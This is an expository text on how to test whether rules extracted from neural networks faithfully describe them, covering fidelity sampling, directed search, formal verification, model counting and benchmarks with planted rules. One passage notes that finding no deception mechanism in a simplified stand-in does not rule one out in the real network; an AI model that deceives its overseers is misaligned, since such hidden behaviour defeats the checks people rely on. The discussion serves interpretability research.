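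Switching to random inputs reduced the rules' accuracy on real cases in 17 of 18 comparisons and left it unchanged in the other. Kodavanti and colleagues suggest that the network is inaccurate where it had little training data, and that the rules reproduced its behaviour there. If so, the switch might have made the rules a better description of the network over the full range of inputs. The paper doesn't report fidelity on new random inputs, which would show whether it did.

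But the rules from random inputs sometimes described the network less well on real patients. Fidelity certainly fell in three of the six breast cancer comparisons, for example from at least 91.7% to at most 90.4% on middle cases at the 90% split. This is probably partly because the random inputs' features were drawn independently. The breast cancer features include the radius and area of cell nuclei, so a random input can combine a tiny radius with a huge area. When some of a rule set's conditions are used to cover such inputs, fewer are left to cover real patients.

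Fidelity can also fall when the inputs shift in one direction but not when they shift in another. *Faithful to What?* trained a network on California house prices from the middle 80% of the income distribution and fitted a linear surrogate to it. The surrogate's fidelity score was about 0.65 on middle-income and high-income homes but 0.289 on the low-income tail. The score divides the surrogate's error by the variance of the network's predictions, so part of the fall could reflect less varied predictions for low-income homes.

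### Simplified models that diverge on new inputs

The best-known experiment on this problem compares networks with simplified versions of themselves instead of with rules. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on strings of nested brackets. The strings used 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep, and the network had to predict which type closed next. It was perfect on familiar nesting patterns, nearly perfect on new ones, and about 75% accurate on strings with deeper nesting.

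The simplifications all changed attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier positions the network draws on. Two used 1,000 training strings to compress the vectors used to compute attention, one by keeping only a few dimensions and the other by replacing each vector with the nearest of a fixed set of cluster centres. Clustering has long been used to extract rules from recurrent networks. A third used no data and put all attention on the highest-scoring position.

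With only four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns. It diverged considerably on new patterns, although the original still got almost all of them right, so anyone who relied on the simplified model would have underestimated the network. The version that forced attention onto one position stayed close to the original on every test except deeper nesting. There it was slightly more accurate than the original, so relying on it would have meant overestimating the network.

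Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in larger transformers trained on Java code. Simplified versions matched the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, especially when the next character closed a bracket or repeated an earlier name. For repeated names, simplifying one attention component cut agreement to 75% on Java and to as low as 61% on the unseen languages. They found no clear gap on more deeply nested Java. In human-written code, the surrounding text also gives clues to the right bracket, so losing some detail in attention may matter less.

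The models were small, and the experiments simplified one component at a time. Friedman and colleagues give two possible reasons for the gaps. The data used to fit the simplification may lack something that the new inputs require, or the simplification may discard features that are weak in the network but important for generalizing. If the data is the reason, fitting the simplification to the new kind of input should help.

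Later work on a different kind of explanation gives this some support. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which describe a network's internal activity as combinations of learned features, in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*. They argue that a shift in the inputs changes the main directions in which the activity varies, so features learned on the old inputs fit less well. Under stated conditions, they prove that the avoidable part of the resulting error is bounded above and below by multiples of the squared distance between the old and new sets of directions. In their tests, realigning the features with unlabelled examples of the new inputs matched or beat full retraining. They did not repeat the bracket experiments, and their method requires samples of the new inputs, which an evaluator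 may not have in advance.

The same problem limits safety claims. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on networks' internal mechanisms, discusses the case of researchers who look for a deception mechanism in a simplified stand-in for a network and find none. They can conclude only that they didn't find one in the stand-in.

### How many inputs are enough

Suppose the rules and the network disagree on a share d of inputs from some distribution. The chance of seeing no disagreement in n independent draws is

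(1 − d)ⁿ

If an explanation disagrees with the network on 1% of inputs, the probability of finding no disagreement in 300 random inputs is 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049. An evaluator who finds none can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the disagreement rate is below about 1%. In general, the limit for n inputs is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 inputs. TREPAN's rule for leaves uses the same logic with a looser limit of 5%, for which 59 unanimous answers would be enough, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

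A single disagreement in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%. With 24 disagreements, estimated fidelity is 92%, give or take about three points.

The calculation is valid only for inputs that played no part in fitting or choosing the rules. An evaluator who tests ten rule sets on the same 300 inputs has ten chances of finding one with no disagreements by luck, and a simple correction for this raises the limit to 1.75%. The limit is also much weaker for a rare class than overall. If a network flags 2% of patients, a sample of 300 will contain about six flagged patients. Perfect agreement on those six is compatible with a disagreement rate of up to 39% among flagged patients.

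The limit holds only for the distribution that supplied the inputs. If no input is more than k times as likely under a second distribution as under the first, the limit for the second is k times as large. With k = 5, a limit of 1% becomes 5%. If the second distribution includes inputs that could never have appeared in the sample, such as extreme cases when the evaluator sampled only middle ones, no such k exists and the test gives no limit for the second distribution.

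### Searching for disagreements

Random sampling is a slow way to find rare failures. If the rules and the network disagree on one input in 100,000, a random sample of 300 will miss the problem 99.7% of the time. A directed search tests inputs where disagreement is likely. It can start from an input on which the network's scores for two labels are nearly equal, then change one feature at a time and compare the network's answer with that of the rules after each change. Inputs near the thresholds in the rules are also good candidates.

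Craven's elevator network illustrates why inputs with close scores are a useful starting point. The network estimated the value of stopping at a floor and the value of continuing, then chose the action with the higher value. The extracted tree nearly always agreed with the network when one action was clearly better, and most disagreements occurred where the two values were almost equal. Such disagreements may matter little in an elevator, but in a loan decision they can be the difference between approval and refusal.

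One confirmed disagreement is enough to disprove a claim that the rules always match the network. But a search for disagreements selects inputs that are likely to produce them, so the share it finds is not an estimate of the overall disagreement rate. If it tries 60 inputs and finds 50 disagreements, the rules match the network on 17% of those inputs but could still match it on 99.999% of ordinary inputs. TREPAN gives rare failures less weight by multiplying the disagreement at each leaf by the share of inputs that reach it. If the search draws inputs at random with known probabilities, an evaluator can make a similar correction by giving less weight to inputs that the search made more likely.

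A search that finds no disagreements between the rules and the network doesn't give a fidelity percentage unless the evaluator knows how likely the search was to find a disagreement if one existed. The evaluator can test the search by altering a rule on purpose and seeing whether the search finds the resulting mismatch. If a search finds disagreements, the evaluator can use them to repair the rules and then measure fidelity on a fresh random sample. Some methods for extracting automata include this cycle of search and repair in the extraction, through equivalence queries.

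## Proving that a rule holds for every input

Testing a sample of inputs can show that a rule and a network rarely disagree, but it can't prove that they always agree. For some networks, software can analyze all the inputs at once and either find one on which the rule fails or prove that none exists.

### Sound rules and complete rules

A rule set is *sound* over a set of inputs if it never derives an output that the network does not give. It is *complete* if it derives every output that the network does give. Consider a single unit with three yes-or-no inputs, which fires when

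2·x₁ + 2·x₂ + x₃ ≥ 3

The rule "IF x₁ AND x₂ THEN the unit fires" is sound, because the sum is at least 4 whenever both inputs are on. It is not complete, because the unit also fires on (1,0,1) and (0,1,1), where the sum is 3. The rule "IF x₁ THEN the unit fires" is not sound, because the unit does not fire on (1,0,0), where the sum is only 2. Checking all eight inputs shows that the unit fires exactly when at least two of the three are on, even though x₃ has half the weight of the others.

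| The unit fires if | Sound? | Complete? | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | Yes | No, misses (1,0,1) and (0,1,1) | 6 of 8 |
| x₁ | No, fails on (1,0,0) | No, misses (0,1,1) | 6 of 8 |
| x₁ or x₂ | No, fails on (1,0,0) and (0,1,0) | Yes | 6 of 8 |
| at least two of the three | Yes | Yes | 8 of 8 |

The first three explanations have the same fidelity, with "does not fire" as the default, but they don't give a reader the same guarantees. The unit always fires when x₁ and x₂ are both on and never fires when both are off, but x₁ alone doesn't determine whether it fires. A rule without exceptions also holds however often each input occurs, so the evaluator only has to choose a set of inputs, not a distribution over them.

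A perfect record on a sample is much weaker than a proof. In *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*, Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025) replicated a method that uses rules about the activity of a network's neurons to detect features of an image, such as a particular digit. They kept only rules that made no mistakes on the training images. On new images, these rules were right 99.6% of the time for handwritten digits and 99.4% for lymphoma slides. In the original study, rules that also made no mistakes on the training images averaged 76.7% on runway images and 74.3% on road scenes, and one runway rule scored zero.

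### How a solver checks a rule

A solver looks for values that satisfy a list of constraints. To check a rule, an evaluator gives it a description of the network, the rule's condition and the opposite of the rule's conclusion. For "IF x₁ THEN the unit fires", the constraints are

x₁ = 1 and 2·x₁ + 2·x₂ + x₃ ≤ 2

The solver returns the counterexample x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 0. For "IF x₁ AND x₂ THEN the unit fires", the second constraint becomes 4 + x₃ ≤ 2. No value of x₃ satisfies it, so the rule is sound. To check completeness, the evaluator asks the solver for an input on which the unit fires but no rule applies.

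The same method works for whole networks. Every unit in a Boolean network is either on or off, so a short list of logical clauses can describe each one. The example unit needs six clauses. Three make it on when any two inputs are on, and three make it off when any two are off. A SAT solver, which searches for true-or-false values that satisfy such clauses, can then look for a counterexample.

Most modern networks have units that can take any value in a range. A ReLU unit, the most common kind, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Once we fix which units are positive, the network's output is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and linear programming can check the rule. However, k units have up to 2ᵏ combinations of positive and zero outputs, too many to check one by one in a large network.

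Current verifiers avoid most of this work through *branch and bound*, which De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) describe in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*. The verifier calculates a lower bound on the margin by which the expected label beats the others across the whole region. If the bound is positive, the label can't change anywhere in the region. If not, the verifier splits the problem in two, typically by assuming that one unit is positive in one half and zero in the other, and calculates a bound for each half. It continues until it finds a proof or a counterexample. If it runs out of time first, whether the rule holds remains unknown.

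### How hard the check can be

Wurm's *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* classifies how hard each type of rule is to check. Propositional rules compare individual inputs with constants, oblique rules compare weighted sums with constants, and M-of-N rules count how many conditions hold. Wurm proves that checking any of these is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. The same is true for Boolean networks, where he treats propositional and oblique rules as one type.

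A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short justification that a computer can verify quickly. For a false rule about a Boolean network, a counterexample is enough. For a ReLU network, Wurm uses a list of which units are positive and similar information about the rule's conditions. Linear programming then confirms that a matching input exists. "Complete" means the problem is as hard as any in its class. A method that checked every such rule in polynomial time would therefore prove P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

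Even a short rule can be hard to check. Wurm proves this for ReLU networks by turning a logical puzzle into a network that outputs 1 on some input if the puzzle has a solution, and always stays below 1 if it doesn't. The rule "IF every input is between 0 and 1 THEN the output is below 1" is then true exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so checking the rule is as hard as solving the puzzle. This is a worst-case result, and a solver may still check a rule quickly for a particular network.

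Wurm calls a rule set *consistent* if some network could obey all its rules, and *exhaustive* if it allows at most one output for each input. The rules "IF x ≤ 0 THEN the output is 0" and "IF x ≥ 0 THEN the output is 0" have both properties, because only the constant function 0 obeys them. Without the second rule, the set is still consistent but no longer exhaustive, because it leaves positive inputs unrestricted. Both rules together are false of almost every network, so checking for these properties cannot replace comparing the rules with the network itself.

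Exhaustive rules are also impossible to find for most ReLU networks if the output is a number. Wurm proves that a finite, consistent set of propositional, oblique and M-of-N rules can determine the numerical output only if it is constant. Otherwise, there is some small region where the output varies but no rule's condition changes between true and false. A slightly different network could produce the same outputs at different points in that region and still obey every rule. A finite set of rules can still determine a classifier's labels. For example, two rules fully describe the labels of a classifier that answers "positive" when x ≥ 0 and "negative" otherwise, even if no finite list gives its exact score.

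### Proving rules with validity intervals

Thrun (1994), in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, verified extracted rules with a method called validity-interval analysis, although Wurm later wrote that, to his knowledge, nobody had tried to verify such rules before. The method gives every unit a range of possible values and uses linear programming to narrow those ranges, working forwards and backwards through the layers. To prove that every input in a region belongs to class C, Thrun added the condition that the output was not C. If the constraints then contradicted each other, the region contained no exceptions.

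This procedure can prove a rule, but it can also fail to prove a true one because it analyses each layer of weights separately. This makes its ranges wider than necessary, which can hide a contradiction. Branch and bound also has loose bounds, but it can keep splitting the problem until they are tight enough.

Thrun trained a network to predict the position of a robot arm from its joint angles, then extracted rules for which positions would avoid hitting the table. He started from random positions and widened each rule for as long as the analysis could prove it. One rule needed limits on only two joints and covered 17.1% of all configurations. But full coverage was out of reach:

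| Rules extracted | Share of configurations covered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30.2% |
| 100 | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 84.4% |

The rules are sound but not complete, because the boundary between safe and unsafe positions is curved and no finite number of box-shaped rules can fill the space beside it. The proofs cover the network's behavior, not the arm's, so a sound rule can repeat the network's mistakes.

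Thrun also suggested taking candidate rules from an ordinary decision tree and then trying to prove them. An evaluator can now do the same with rules from any extraction method, using a solver instead of the intervals.

Other work on verification came before Wurm's paper. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (2020) cites a 2019 method by Shih, Darwiche and Choi for verifying binarized networks, whose weights and activations are all −1 or 1. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) cites eight works, the earliest from 2021, that produced explanations of neural networks with provable guarantees. Wurm's contribution is better described as showing how hard the problem is for different kinds of rules.

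### Measuring the precision of Anchors by counting

When a rule has exceptions, counting them shows how close it is to being sound. Anchors, a method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), gives one rule for each prediction. For someone whom a network classifies as earning over $50,000, the rule might be "IF white AND male THEN over $50,000". A rule's *precision* is the share of inputs satisfying it that the network labels as the rule predicts, so a sound rule has a precision of 100%. Anchors estimates precision by sampling and then, according to *MAnchors* (2025), picks the rule with the widest coverage among those that reach a chosen precision with a chosen level of confidence.

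Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, tested these estimates. They wrote the network, the rule and the definition of a valid input as one logical formula and used a program to count its solutions:

precision = (valid inputs that satisfy the rule and get the label) / (valid inputs that satisfy the rule)

For the three-input unit, four inputs satisfy "x₁" and the unit fires on three of them, so the rule's precision is 75%.

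The experiment used binarized networks, which can be translated exactly into logic. Each unit compares a whole-number sum with a threshold, so rounding a threshold of 2.3 up to 3 doesn't change its output on any input. The researchers trained three networks, each on a different dataset and with about 25 neurons per layer. The networks predicted income with 82% accuracy, loan approval with 83% and reoffending with 63%. Even at this size, the formulas had between 80,000 and 290,000 clauses, too many for exact counting, so the researchers used an approximate counter, ApproxMC3.

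They counted once over all valid inputs and once over inputs close to the one Anchors was explaining. They concluded that Anchors' precision estimates were fairly accurate for some datasets and rather inaccurate for others. The choice of distribution may explain part of the difference, because counting weights every valid input equally and a sampler may not.

The guarantee on the counts is also looser than the word "rigorous" suggests. With the settings used, each count has at least an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true number. Dividing one count by another can increase the error to a factor of 3.24, so when the estimated precision is 50%, the guarantee allows a true precision anywhere from about 15% to 100%. Narodytska and colleagues relied on the much smaller errors seen in practice, which were around 4% in earlier studies and similar in their own preliminary experiments.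 These results make the figures believable but don't prove that they are accurate.

Later work suggests that counting is most useful when the required precision is very high. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) found in preliminary experiments that sampling and counting gave similar results for precision thresholds up to 97%, and used counting for binarized networks with a threshold of 99%. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) introduced a counter that handles binarized networks directly, without extra variables, which makes counting much more efficient. The counter also produces a certificate that a separate program can check, so users don't have to trust the counter itself.

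### Guaranteed rules for a single decision

Other methods build a sound rule for one decision from the start. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, proposed this approach as an alternative to heuristic explanations, which carry no guarantee of quality. A *sufficient* explanation is a set of features whose values determine the network's label, whatever values the other features take. It is *minimal* if removing any one feature would make it insufficient. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes the standard procedure for finding a minimal explanation: start with all the features, then go through them in turn, removing each one if a verifier proves that the rest are still sufficient.

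The final rule can depend on the order in which conditions are removed. Suppose that a network computes the MONK-1 rule, which classifies a robot as positive if its head and body have the same shape or its jacket is red. For a robot with a round head, a round body and a red jacket, removing the jacket condition first leaves "IF the head is round AND the body is round THEN positive". Removing the head condition first leaves "IF the jacket is red THEN positive". Both rules are sound and minimal, so a proof doesn't establish that a rule is the only explanation of a decision.

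The jacket rule is shorter, but finding the shortest explanation is harder in general than finding a minimal one. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes that for general networks the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, a level above NP. It shows that the task becomes tractable for some networks that add up the contributions of small groups of features, if the groups are few and overlap little.

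Proofs for large networks usually cover only small changes to one input. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban give the example of a breast cancer classifier with nine features. The standard procedure returned three features as the explanation, but the verifier had timed out on two of them. The three features still guarantee the label within the permitted changes, but those two may be unnecessary. The researchers therefore proposed labelling such features "unknown" to distinguish them from those for which the verifier had found a change of label.

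This distinction matters more as networks grow. Earlier methods for finding minimal explanations worked poorly beyond tens of ReLU units, but De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban applied their method to an image classifier with about 230,000 units. For one handwritten digit, the standard explanation covered so much of the image that it was nearly useless. The new version identified a small group of pixels that could change the label, though the effect of many other pixels remained unknown.

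### Converting a whole network into rules

Rules converted exactly from a network need no separate check, because they agree with it by construction. Lal and Mithal's NN2Rules, included in the error comparison above, does this for small ReLU networks with categorical inputs. Their example network decides whether a tomato is ripe from its colour (red or yellow) and size (small, medium or big). Both hidden units output 1 if the tomato is red and either medium or big, and 0 otherwise. The network classifies the tomato as ripe if the total is at least 1, so the rule is that a tomato is ripe if it is red and not small.

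For larger networks, the algorithm begins with the first layer. It lists the combinations of feature values that make each unit positive or zero, with a formula for the unit's output in each case. It then combines these lists layer by layer until it has rules for the final label. Lal and Mithal applied this to networks with only nine hidden units and still got some very long lists:

| Dataset | Possible inputs | Distinct positive training examples | Rules in the full list | Rules after pruning |
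|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 108,864 | 1,793 | 12,802 | 553 |
| Contraception | 18,432 | 344 | 2,064 | 134 |
| Nursery | 12,960 | 6,663 | 280 | 242 |
| Cars | 1,728 | 414 | 182 | 163 |

On the income data, the full list is seven times as long as a list that memorizes every positive training example. This is partly because the algorithm considers features in a fixed order, which splits some broad rules into many narrow ones.

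If the list is pruned to the rules that the training examples satisfy, it no longer matches the network exactly. But all the rules are for the positive class, and each remaining rule is still sound, so whenever the pruned list gives "positive", the network does too. The two disagree only on inputs that the network labels positive and the pruned list labels negative by default. The overall fidelity figure doesn't show that the positive answers can be trusted completely.

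### Networks designed to be read exactly

Some researchers instead restrict the network so that translating it into exact rules is practical. In *Neural Network-Based Rule Models with Truth Tables*, Benamira, Guérand and colleagues (2023) built networks from small blocks, each with at most nine yes-or-no inputs. Nine inputs have 512 combinations, so a program can run each block on all of them and write the results as a logical rule. A weighted vote then combines the rules' outputs, as it does the blocks' outputs in the network.

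The first simplification removes conditions that can't matter. A rule for people born in the UK doesn't also need the condition "not born in the US", because nobody was born in both. The shorter rule can differ from the network on impossible inputs, such as a person born in both countries, but it still matches the network on every valid input.

The second simplification ends the equivalence between the rules and the network. When two blocks give nearly the same outputs, the program deletes one and uses the other's output in its place. On inputs where the two blocks differed, the total vote may change, and the label can flip in either direction. Neither label is therefore guaranteed to match the network's, whereas the pruned NN2Rules list still guarantees one of them. After both simplifications, the total size of the rules for the income data fell from 909 to 673, and accuracy fell from 84.6%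 to 84.2%. On data about reoffending, size fell from 343 to 155 and accuracy stayed at 66.4%, but unchanged accuracy doesn't show that the labels stayed the same. Benamira and colleagues don't report fidelity after this step.

The restriction reduced accuracy only slightly in these tests, but the rules can still be hard to read. On the income data, the larger version of the model needed 288 rules to reach 85.1% accuracy, while a rule-based linear model reached 85.2% with 16 rules.

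The networks in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* can be read exactly as logical formulas when their weights are −1, 0 or 1 and their biases are suitable whole numbers. Each unit keeps its output between 0 and 1. A unit with inputs x and y, both with weight 1, and a bias of −1 outputs max(0, x + y − 1), which is "x and y" when the inputs are 0 or 1. With a bias of 0, it outputs min(1, x + y), which is "x or y" for the same inputs.

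Training produces fractional weights, so the program pushes them towards whole numbers and then rounds them. Rounding the weights can change the network's outputs, unlike rounding the thresholds of a binarized network, so any guarantee applies only to the rounded network and not to the original. Even with whole-number weights, a unit may not match a logical operation. The program then substitutes the closest formula it can find, which no longer corresponds exactly to the unit.

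One training method, designed to produce units that can be read directly, reached whole-number weights in all ten runs on MONK-3, seven of ten on MONK-1 and MONK-2, and none on breast cancer data. Two other methods always reached whole numbers but generally needed substitute formulas. Across all the experiments, the paper counts only one formula as fully exact. It came from a MONK-3 run with 97.2% accuracy, whereas the ten runs averaged 71.4%.

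That formula is "not (body shape or jacket colour)", where each term presumably stands for one value of the attribute. The paper attributes its errors, 2.8% of the test set, to wrong labels in the data, but the wrong labels in MONK-3 are in the training set. There is a simpler explanation. If the terms mean "octagonal body" and "blue jacket", the formula covers only one of the two ways a robot can be positive. It misses the robots with an octagonal body, a green jacket and a sword, which are exactly 12 of the 432, or 2.8%. The formula may describe the network perfectly, but the network has learned only part of the rule that generated the data.

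## Building a test from known rules

The gap in the MONK-3 formula is visible only because Thrun and colleagues published the rule behind the labels. Most datasets come without such a rule, and nobody can look up the true explanation of a trained network. *Zorro* (2021) calls this problem the ground-truth dilemma.

Researchers can test an extraction method against rules they chose themselves. They can label a dataset with known rules and train a network on it, as in the MONK's problems, or skip the training and give the method a model that already consists of known rules. A trained network is the realistic test case, but it may have learned something other than the rules that produced its labels. With a ready-made rule system, researchers know exactly what the model does, but a method that explains it well may still fail on a trained network.

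### Using a rule system as the model

Guidotti (2021), in *Evaluating local explanation methods on ground truth*, built a generator of synthetic, transparent classifiers for which the reason for every decision is known in advance. He did this because fidelity can't distinguish between explanations that lead to the same decision. For example, if a robot has a red jacket and a matching head and body, a rule about its jacket and a rule about its shape lead to the same decision. If the model uses only the jacket rule, then only the jacket explanation is right, which can be confirmed by checking the model's rules.

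This approach suits extraction methods that use only inputs and outputs. It can't test decompositional methods, because they need weights and hidden units, which a rule list doesn't have. Evaluators can test those methods on compiled networks, whose weights come from a known program.

Rule systems are also easier to explain than trained networks. A rule system ignores irrelevant features and changes its answer exactly at a threshold, whereas a trained network may respond a little to every feature and change its answers along a curved boundary, as in Thrun's robot-arm example. A method that produces decision trees also has an advantage when the hidden model is a decision tree. Failure on a known rule system is therefore strong evidence against a method, but success does not show that the method will explain trained networks accurately.

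### Planting rules in a dataset

A small example shows the choices involved in the other design. Take ten yes-or-no features, x₁ to x₁₀, and these planted rules:

```
IF x1 AND x2          THEN positive
IF x3 AND x4 AND x5   THEN positive
OTHERWISE             negative
```

1. Choose the features. With ten yes-or-no features, an evaluator can run the network on all 1,024 inputs. Many more features test whether an extraction method scales, but the evaluator then has to sample.
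2. Choose the number and length of the rules. If each feature is on half the time, independently of the others, a rule with k conditions applies to one input in 2ᵏ. Short rules are easy to learn and easy to extract, even for a tree trained on the labels alone. A rule with ten conditions applies to about ten rows in 10,000, so the network may never learn it.
3. Decide how far the rules overlap. Here both rules apply to one input in 32, and on those inputs either rule alone gives the right label. More overlap makes it harder to tell from the outputs whether the network learned both. Rules for different classes must exclude each other or come with a convention for clashes.
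4. Check the class balance. These rules make 1/4 + 1/8 − 1/32 = 34.4% of inputs positive, so an empty rule list that always answers "negative" is 65.6% accurate. Balanced classes reduce this free credit, while a rare class tests whether a method can find rules with few examples.
5. Add irrelevant features. Here x₇ to x₁₀ have no effect on the label, so any extracted rule that depends on them contradicts the planted ones. Without irrelevant features, the evaluator can't detect this kind of mistake.
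6. Add correlated features. Suppose x₆ has no effect on the label either, but has the same value as x₁ in 95% of rows. The network may then rely on x₆ instead of x₁. Real data often contains such pairs, but each one gives the planted rules a rival.
7. Decide on noise. Wrong labels in the training set, like the 5% in MONK-3, test whether the network and the extraction method can ignore them. The test labels should stay clean, because with 5% of them flipped even a perfect copy of the planted rules would score only 95%.
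8. Sample the inputs, label them and hold some out. With so few possible inputs, a random 80/20 split of 10,000 rows would leave about 98% of the held-out rows with an exact copy in the training set. Holding out an input together with all its copies avoids this.

Similar designs exist for other kinds of data, such as LogInfer, which plants rules in knowledge graphs.

### González's Boolean formulas

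In *Reconstruction of Boolean Functions from Deep Neural Networks*, González (2017) automated the choice of rules. Her program picked groups of variables at random, joined them with alternating ANDs and ORs, and negated a group one time in five. It halved a variable's chance of selection after each use, which limited the overlap between groups. She then simplified each formula and kept those with at least five variables and at least ten inputs in each class. This left 19 formulas with 6 to 14 variables. She added a twentieth, the parity function on eight inputs, which depends on whether the number of "on" inputs is odd or even.

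She trained each network on every possible input until it made no mistakes. This guarantees that the network agrees with the formula everywhere, but it doesn't show how the network computes its answers. It also makes fidelity and accuracy equal, so she reported only accuracy.

When the extraction program could choose its own cut-offs for the activity of hidden units, it recovered almost all the formulas with at least 95% accuracy. Some of these scores are less impressive than they look because the classes are unbalanced. One formula is true for only 13 of its 128 inputs, so a rule list that always outputs "false" is 89.8% accurate.

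González also compared extraction with a decision tree trained on the labels. In one version, the extraction program and the tree were both given a quarter of the inputs, and she tested the extracted rules and the tree on the rest. Rules extracted from the original networks were not significantly better than the tree. When she first pruned unnecessary connections from the networks, the extracted rules did better than the tree on 16 of 20 formulas. The networks had been trained on every input, so they contained information that the tree lacked, but the extraction program used it well only after pruning.

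She also left out irrelevant features, because methods that prune the network would have removed them and gained what she considered an unfair advantage. This seems too cautious, since a good extraction method should ignore irrelevant features.

Parity was by far the hardest formula. Knowing even seven of the eight inputs gives no clue to the answer, so a program that builds a tree one condition at a time finds no useful first condition. A list of rules for the "odd" cases also needs 128 rules with eight conditions each. González got acceptable results in only two configurations, with accuracies of 90.2% and 80.1%, both after pruning. A benchmark made only of short, separate rules would not have revealed this weakness.

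### Random rules for a network built from ANDs and ORs

In *Neuro-symbolic Rule Learning in Real-world Classification Tasks*, Baugh, Cingillioglu and Russo (2023) used planted rules to find where an extraction process loses accuracy. Their network has one layer of units that approximate AND and another of units that approximate OR. After training, they prune weights that matter little, then use a threshold to set each remaining weight to zero or to a fixed positive or negative value. They can then read rules directly from the connections.

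Each of the four tasks had a randomly generated set of rules and 10,000 generated samples without noise. Of these samples, 6,400 were for training, 1,600 for validation and 2,000 for testing.

| Task | After training | After pruning | After thresholding | Extracted rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one of 3 classes | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.974 |
| Exactly one of 25 classes | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.227 | 0.226 |
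| Any of 3 labels | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Any of 25 labels | 1.000 | 0.967 | 0.987 | 0.987 |

The first two tasks use Jaccard scores, which give only partial credit when the model picks the correct class along with others. The other two use macro F1 scores, which penalize both missed labels and false alarms and are averaged over all labels.

With 25 exclusive classes, almost all of the loss occurs at thresholding. Baugh and colleagues attribute such losses to the difficulty of keeping many classes mutually exclusive after the weights change, and there is no comparable loss when an input can have several labels. The extracted rules score almost the same as the thresholded network, so extraction itself adds little loss. But thresholding has already changed the network's behavior, so the rules describe a different network from the one the researchers trained.

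The planted rules exposed this problem much more clearly than real data with the same number of classes. On 25 species from a collection of bird descriptions, the extracted rules scored 0.933. One likely reason is that the researchers had cleaned the bird data so that every bird of a species had identical attributes in both the training and test sets. The test set therefore contained at most 25 different inputs, all of which had appeared in training. With all 200 species, the score fell to 0.225.

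All of these scores compare outputs with the correct labels. Baugh and colleagues don't report whether the extracted rules resemble the random rules they planted.

### When the network learned a different rule

The main error in tests of this kind is to compare the extracted rules with the planted ones without checking that the network learned the planted rules. As the fever example showed, the network can follow a different rule from the one used to generate the labels.

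González's parity function shows how much a trained network can differ from the planted rule. She trained extra networks on part of the data and tested them on the remaining inputs. Networks trained on half of the inputs were right on 45.9% of the others, slightly worse than guessing. Accuracy rose to 69.4% with three quarters of the inputs and to 92.3% with nine tenths. An explanation that returned the parity function for a network trained on half the data would match the planted rule perfectly but mispredict the network on more than half of the unseen inputs.

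Poor accuracy reveals the problem in this case, but it can't in the dataset that Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) built for *Right for the Right Reasons*. The images were 5×5 pixels, in four colours. In every image of one class, the four corners had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true of any image. A network could therefore classify every image correctly using only the corners, only the middle of the top row, or some mixture of the two.

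Ross and colleagues used two explanation methods, LIME and input gradients (which measure how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly). Both indicated that the network learned the corner rule each time the researchers restarted training. When they penalized the network for being sensitive to the corners, it switched to the top-row rule. With weaker penalties, it used a hybrid of both rules. When they penalized both rules strongly enough, accuracy fell to that of random guessing.

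So the same images and labels can produce accurate networks that follow different rules. If an evaluator had planted the top-row rule and overlooked the corners, an extraction method that correctly reported the corner rule would have scored zero.

Ross and colleagues used explanation methods to identify which rule the network had learned. That is reasonable if the aim is to change the network, but it is circular as a way to evaluate explanation methods. A direct test would use images with matching corners and a repeated colour in the top row, or images with corners that don't match and no repeated colour in the top row. The dataset contains no such images, but they are easy to make.

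### The same error with graphs

*When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber et al., 2021) examines this error in tests of graph neural networks, which make predictions about nodes and the links between them. In the usual test, researchers plant a motif, a small pattern of linked nodes, and treat it as the correct explanation of the label. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarizes Faber et al.'s objections.

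Bias terms, the constants that a network adds to its sums, can make a test built from known rules unreliable. Suppose that every graph contains either motif A or motif B, and that the motif determines the class. A network can learn to detect only B and use a bias term to predict A's class by default. Motif A then plays no part in the computation, so a faithful explanation can't include it, even though the experimenter expects it to. The same can happen with two planted rules for opposite classes, since a network only has to learn one of them.

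Another objection is that trivial answers can score well. If the motif always surrounds the node in question, a method that lists the nearest nodes will seem to have found the explanation without using the network. In tests of extracted rules, the tree trained on labels can do the same. Finally, a network may have learned the task badly, or its design may force it to process parts of the graph outside the motif. In both cases, the explanation method scores poorly because of something the network did.

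Faber and colleagues still recommend synthetic data with known rules. They proposed three new datasets, called infection, community and saturation, to avoid these problems.

The planted pattern can also be larger than the task requires. A common test uses a house-shaped motif, made of a triangle on top of a square. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found that the triangle or the square alone predicts the label almost as well as the whole house. A network could reasonably use only the triangle, and an accurate explanation of that network would score lower for leaving out the square. The proposed remedy is to find the smallest motif that predicts the label and use that as the standard. But a network can also learn a larger pattern than it needs, so the smallest motif is still a guess about what the network uses. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for explanations of graph networks,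 also warns that it isn't always clear whether a model used the supposed ground truth in its decision.

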